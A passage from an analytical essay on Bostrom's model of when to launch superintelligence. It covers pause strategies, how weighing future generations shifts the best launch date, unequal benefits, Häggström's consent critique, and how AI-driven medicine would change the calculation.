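| The first months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% | 27% |
| The year after that | 1 year | 25% | 20% |
| The next few years | 5 years | 5% | 16% |
| Later | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

In this scenario, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years between building AGI and deploying it widely. The pause nearly halves the risk. At the earlier rate of 5% a year, the same improvement would take almost 13 years.

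If people could also choose how fast to develop AGI, the best plan in the model would be to build it at once, pause for the same 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It would mean accepting a risk of 26% instead of 20% in order to launch five years sooner.

Nobody has measured these rates. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from its predecessors, but a fall of 70% a year is an assumption, and the case for hurrying depends on it. Hurrying also makes sense only if the developer can still pause once it has AGI. If competitors made that pause impossible, it would launch at a risk of 50%. Bostrom says any developer's present lead is a few months. That might cover the first 0.3 years of the pause, which cuts the risk by 30%, but probably not the year that follows. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted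 days or weeks.

A developer could also use test results to decide how long to wait. In another version of the model, nobody knows the true risk at first, and each time the system becomes 20% safer, researchers run a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. When AGI is five years away and safety improves by 10% a year before it arrives, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In a different scenario, good results let people launch two years sooner at a slightly higher risk. The tests in the model are crude and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so better tests would be worth more. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a bad result.

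### How a pause can backfire

If nothing visibly dangerous happens during an early pause, Bostrom expects people to conclude that it was pointless and to be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. A pause could also move the work to less careful developers or less cooperative countries. If governments exempted national security, civilian research might stop while military research continued in secret.

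Another danger of a pause is that chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody is allowed to use them for larger models. When the pause ended, AI could advance in one large jump instead of gradually, giving people no chance to get used to intermediate systems.

A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares decision makers to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. The timing rule doesn't cause this by itself. It sets a level of risk instead of a date, so people who repeated the calculation every year would still launch once research had lowered the risk enough. But the pause could become permanent if officials kept moving the threshold or research stalled.

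Bostrom considers three kinds of pause. In the first, the leading developer uses up its lead working on safety. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk of military use. A worldwide ban might prevent work from moving elsewhere, but only with strict enforcement, which could become oppressive. He thinks the United States and China might still agree to stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

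Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these risks is, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully but can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Several of them, including wasted patience and the build-up of chips, are mainly arguments against early or long pauses. He also accepts that calls for a pause may help even if they fail, for example by bringing more money to safety research.

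### Counting future generations

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom took the impersonal view and came to a very different conclusion, that long delays can be right as long as they make extinction less likely. If humanity survives, it could last for an extremely long time and include vastly more people than are alive today. Delay wastes only part of the future that extinction would eliminate. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, so the delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point.

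A simple model that Binder published in 2021, and that Bostrom cites, shows how much the choice of view matters. In the model, the only goal is for humanity to survive and reach a safe future. Waiting makes superintelligence safer but leaves humanity exposed to other causes of extinction, such as engineered diseases. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success equals the yearly risk of extinction from those other causes. If that yearly risk is *λ*, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the risk from launching falls to *λ* / (*λ* + *k*). This is nearly the same formula as before, with the yearly risk of extinction in place of the yearly death rate.

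The table applies both models to a starting risk of 50% and a *k* of 0.1. The rates of 0.1% and 1% are illustrations.

| What the decision maker wants to protect | Yearly loss from waiting | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at the model's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| People now alive, at today's actual death rate | 0.78% | 6.6% | 20 years |
| A government that fears nuclear destruction | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
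| The survival of humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

The third row shows a problem that Bostrom's model leaves out because it has only one decision maker. Suppose the risk of launching is 15%, and then researchers publish a technique that cuts it to 5%. The frightened government had been waiting for the risk to fall to 9%, so it launches at once. Without the technique, it would have launched five years later, at 9%, so the technique helps in this case. But if the government could not otherwise have justified a launch for decades, and other safety work would have continued during that time, publishing the technique could bring forward a launch that humanity as a whole would have been better off postponing.

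Superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay lowers total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and raises total risk if it is comparatively low. So the impersonal view doesn't always favour waiting.

In a related 2024 model by the economist Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, society decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly people lose interest in getting richer. If the AI also reduces deaths from other causes, people should tolerate far more risk. In both models, then, a large gamble looks reasonable more because of extra years of life than because of extra income.

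Not everyone accepts that possible future people should count for so much. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* rejects the case against speeding up AI, which it traces to "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom has said that the person-affecting view could be one part of a sensible moral outlook, though he does not endorse it as the whole truth. He also points out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on generations in the distant future.

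But even modest concern for future generations changes the best launch date. In the main example, the best launch for people now alive comes after nine and a half years, at a risk of 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait 20 years and launch at a risk of 7%. They would still expect to live for about 800 years. Most parents would probably accept that exchange, so the shorter wait is best only for people who give almost no weight to later generations.

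### Unequal gains

In the models, everyone gets the long life if the launch succeeds. Suppose only one person in ten gets it, because the treatments are expensive or a small group controls the AI, and the rest still live for 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and launching would raise the average at any risk below 77%. Nine people in ten would then face a large risk of death for no benefit. Bostrom notes that the country or the people who launch superintelligence might gain more than others, but treats this as outside the paper's scope.

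The calculation also treats death as the worst possible result. If a failed launch could leave people alive under permanent oppression, the tolerable risk would be lower.

In discussion of the paper, a critic raised another difficulty, based on a footnote that lets the risk stand for the share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone dies. Under that reading, killing 19% of people for certain to give the others 1,400 years is just as good as taking a 19% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first plan monstrous, but anyone who cares about the future at all should consider the second worse, because it might leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. He added that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes. His reply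 explains why the first plan seems worse without explaining why the second should seem acceptable.

### Consent and Häggström's critique

The surgery comparison fails because a surgeon's patient has agreed to the risk, whereas a developer that launched superintelligence would impose it on everyone, whether or not they agreed. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not address consent. He accepts that requiring it from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, and proposes the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the sake of living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, but he is surely right that few would accept a 95% risk.

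Even majority consent would leave people's interests in conflict. The old and the ill have good reason to vote for an early launch, but the young have good reason to vote against it because they would lose far more years if it went wrong.

Häggström also argues that people care about things the model leaves out, such as what happens after they die. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while the young would hurry for their grandparents' sake. This reasoning works only for relatives who are already alive. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom said that someone can study the costs and benefits of a choice without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't explain how eight billion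 people should decide.

Häggström's harshest charge is that the paper is a "motte-and-bailey", an argument that makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. He argues that readers will remember that rushing ahead can be worth a high risk of extinction, while Bostrom can tell critics he was only exploring one moral view. The charge is partly fair. The subtitle limits the paper to "existing people" and the text repeats the limit, but the phrase "swift to harbor" sounds like a recommendation. The abstract, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), mentions the limit only as "a person-affecting stance", a term many readers won't know. Bostrom has conceded that people may well quote the paper without its conditions.

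Häggström particularly feared that the argument would encourage Dario Amodei to hurry. In September 2026, Amodei instead called for slower progress, but one executive's public position is little evidence of how others will use the paper.

### If supervised AI delivered the medicine first

In the main model, people have 1,400 years to live with superintelligence or 40 without it. Drexler's services could provide a third option, in which supervised AI improves medicine while researchers keep working on safety. Each death that the services prevented would reduce the harm from waiting. The table uses the basic rule, with a starting risk of 50% and a *k* of 0.1, and assumes that medicine improves immediately.

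| Share of deaths that services prevent | Death rate before launch | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 16%, about the share due to cancer | 2.1% | 17% | 11 years |
| Half | 1.25% | 10% | 16 years |
| 90% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 34 years |
| 97%, as many as superintelligence would | 0.07% | 0% | No launch |

A cure for cancer alone would change little, because people would still die of everything else. Halving deaths from all causes would roughly halve both the loss from each year of waiting and the risk that people should accept at launch. In the last row, superintelligence adds nothing to life expectancy, so no risk is worth taking to live longer.

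Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could make the best launch date much later. He suggests that if everyone knew deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, because no more people would die of ageing in that time than now die of it in ten years.

A lower death rate lengthens the best pause by less in Bostrom's detailed tables than under his basic rule. With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate drops to its lowest level as soon as AGI exists. With a starting risk of 80%, it rises from 2.2 to 7.4 years, or to 22 years if people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. These versions of the model assume that superintelligence also makes life twice as good, which remains a reason to launch even if almost nobody is dying, and that safety research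 slows after the first year or so, which leaves less to gain from a longer wait.

He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would cut deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach people around the world. This is a sound objection to the table's assumption of an immediate improvement, but treatments developed by a superintelligence would face much of the same delay, and his model has the death rate fall on the day of launch. The paper also doesn't estimate how likely a large medical advance is without superintelligence, although the cost of delay depends on that likelihood.

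Waiting for the improvement can be worthwhile even if it takes years to arrive. Suppose supervised services halve the death rate after ten years but have no effect on it before then. Under the basic rule, launching after nine and a half years would give the average person about 899 years of life. Waiting for the new treatments and launching after about 16 years, at a risk of 10%, would give them 923.
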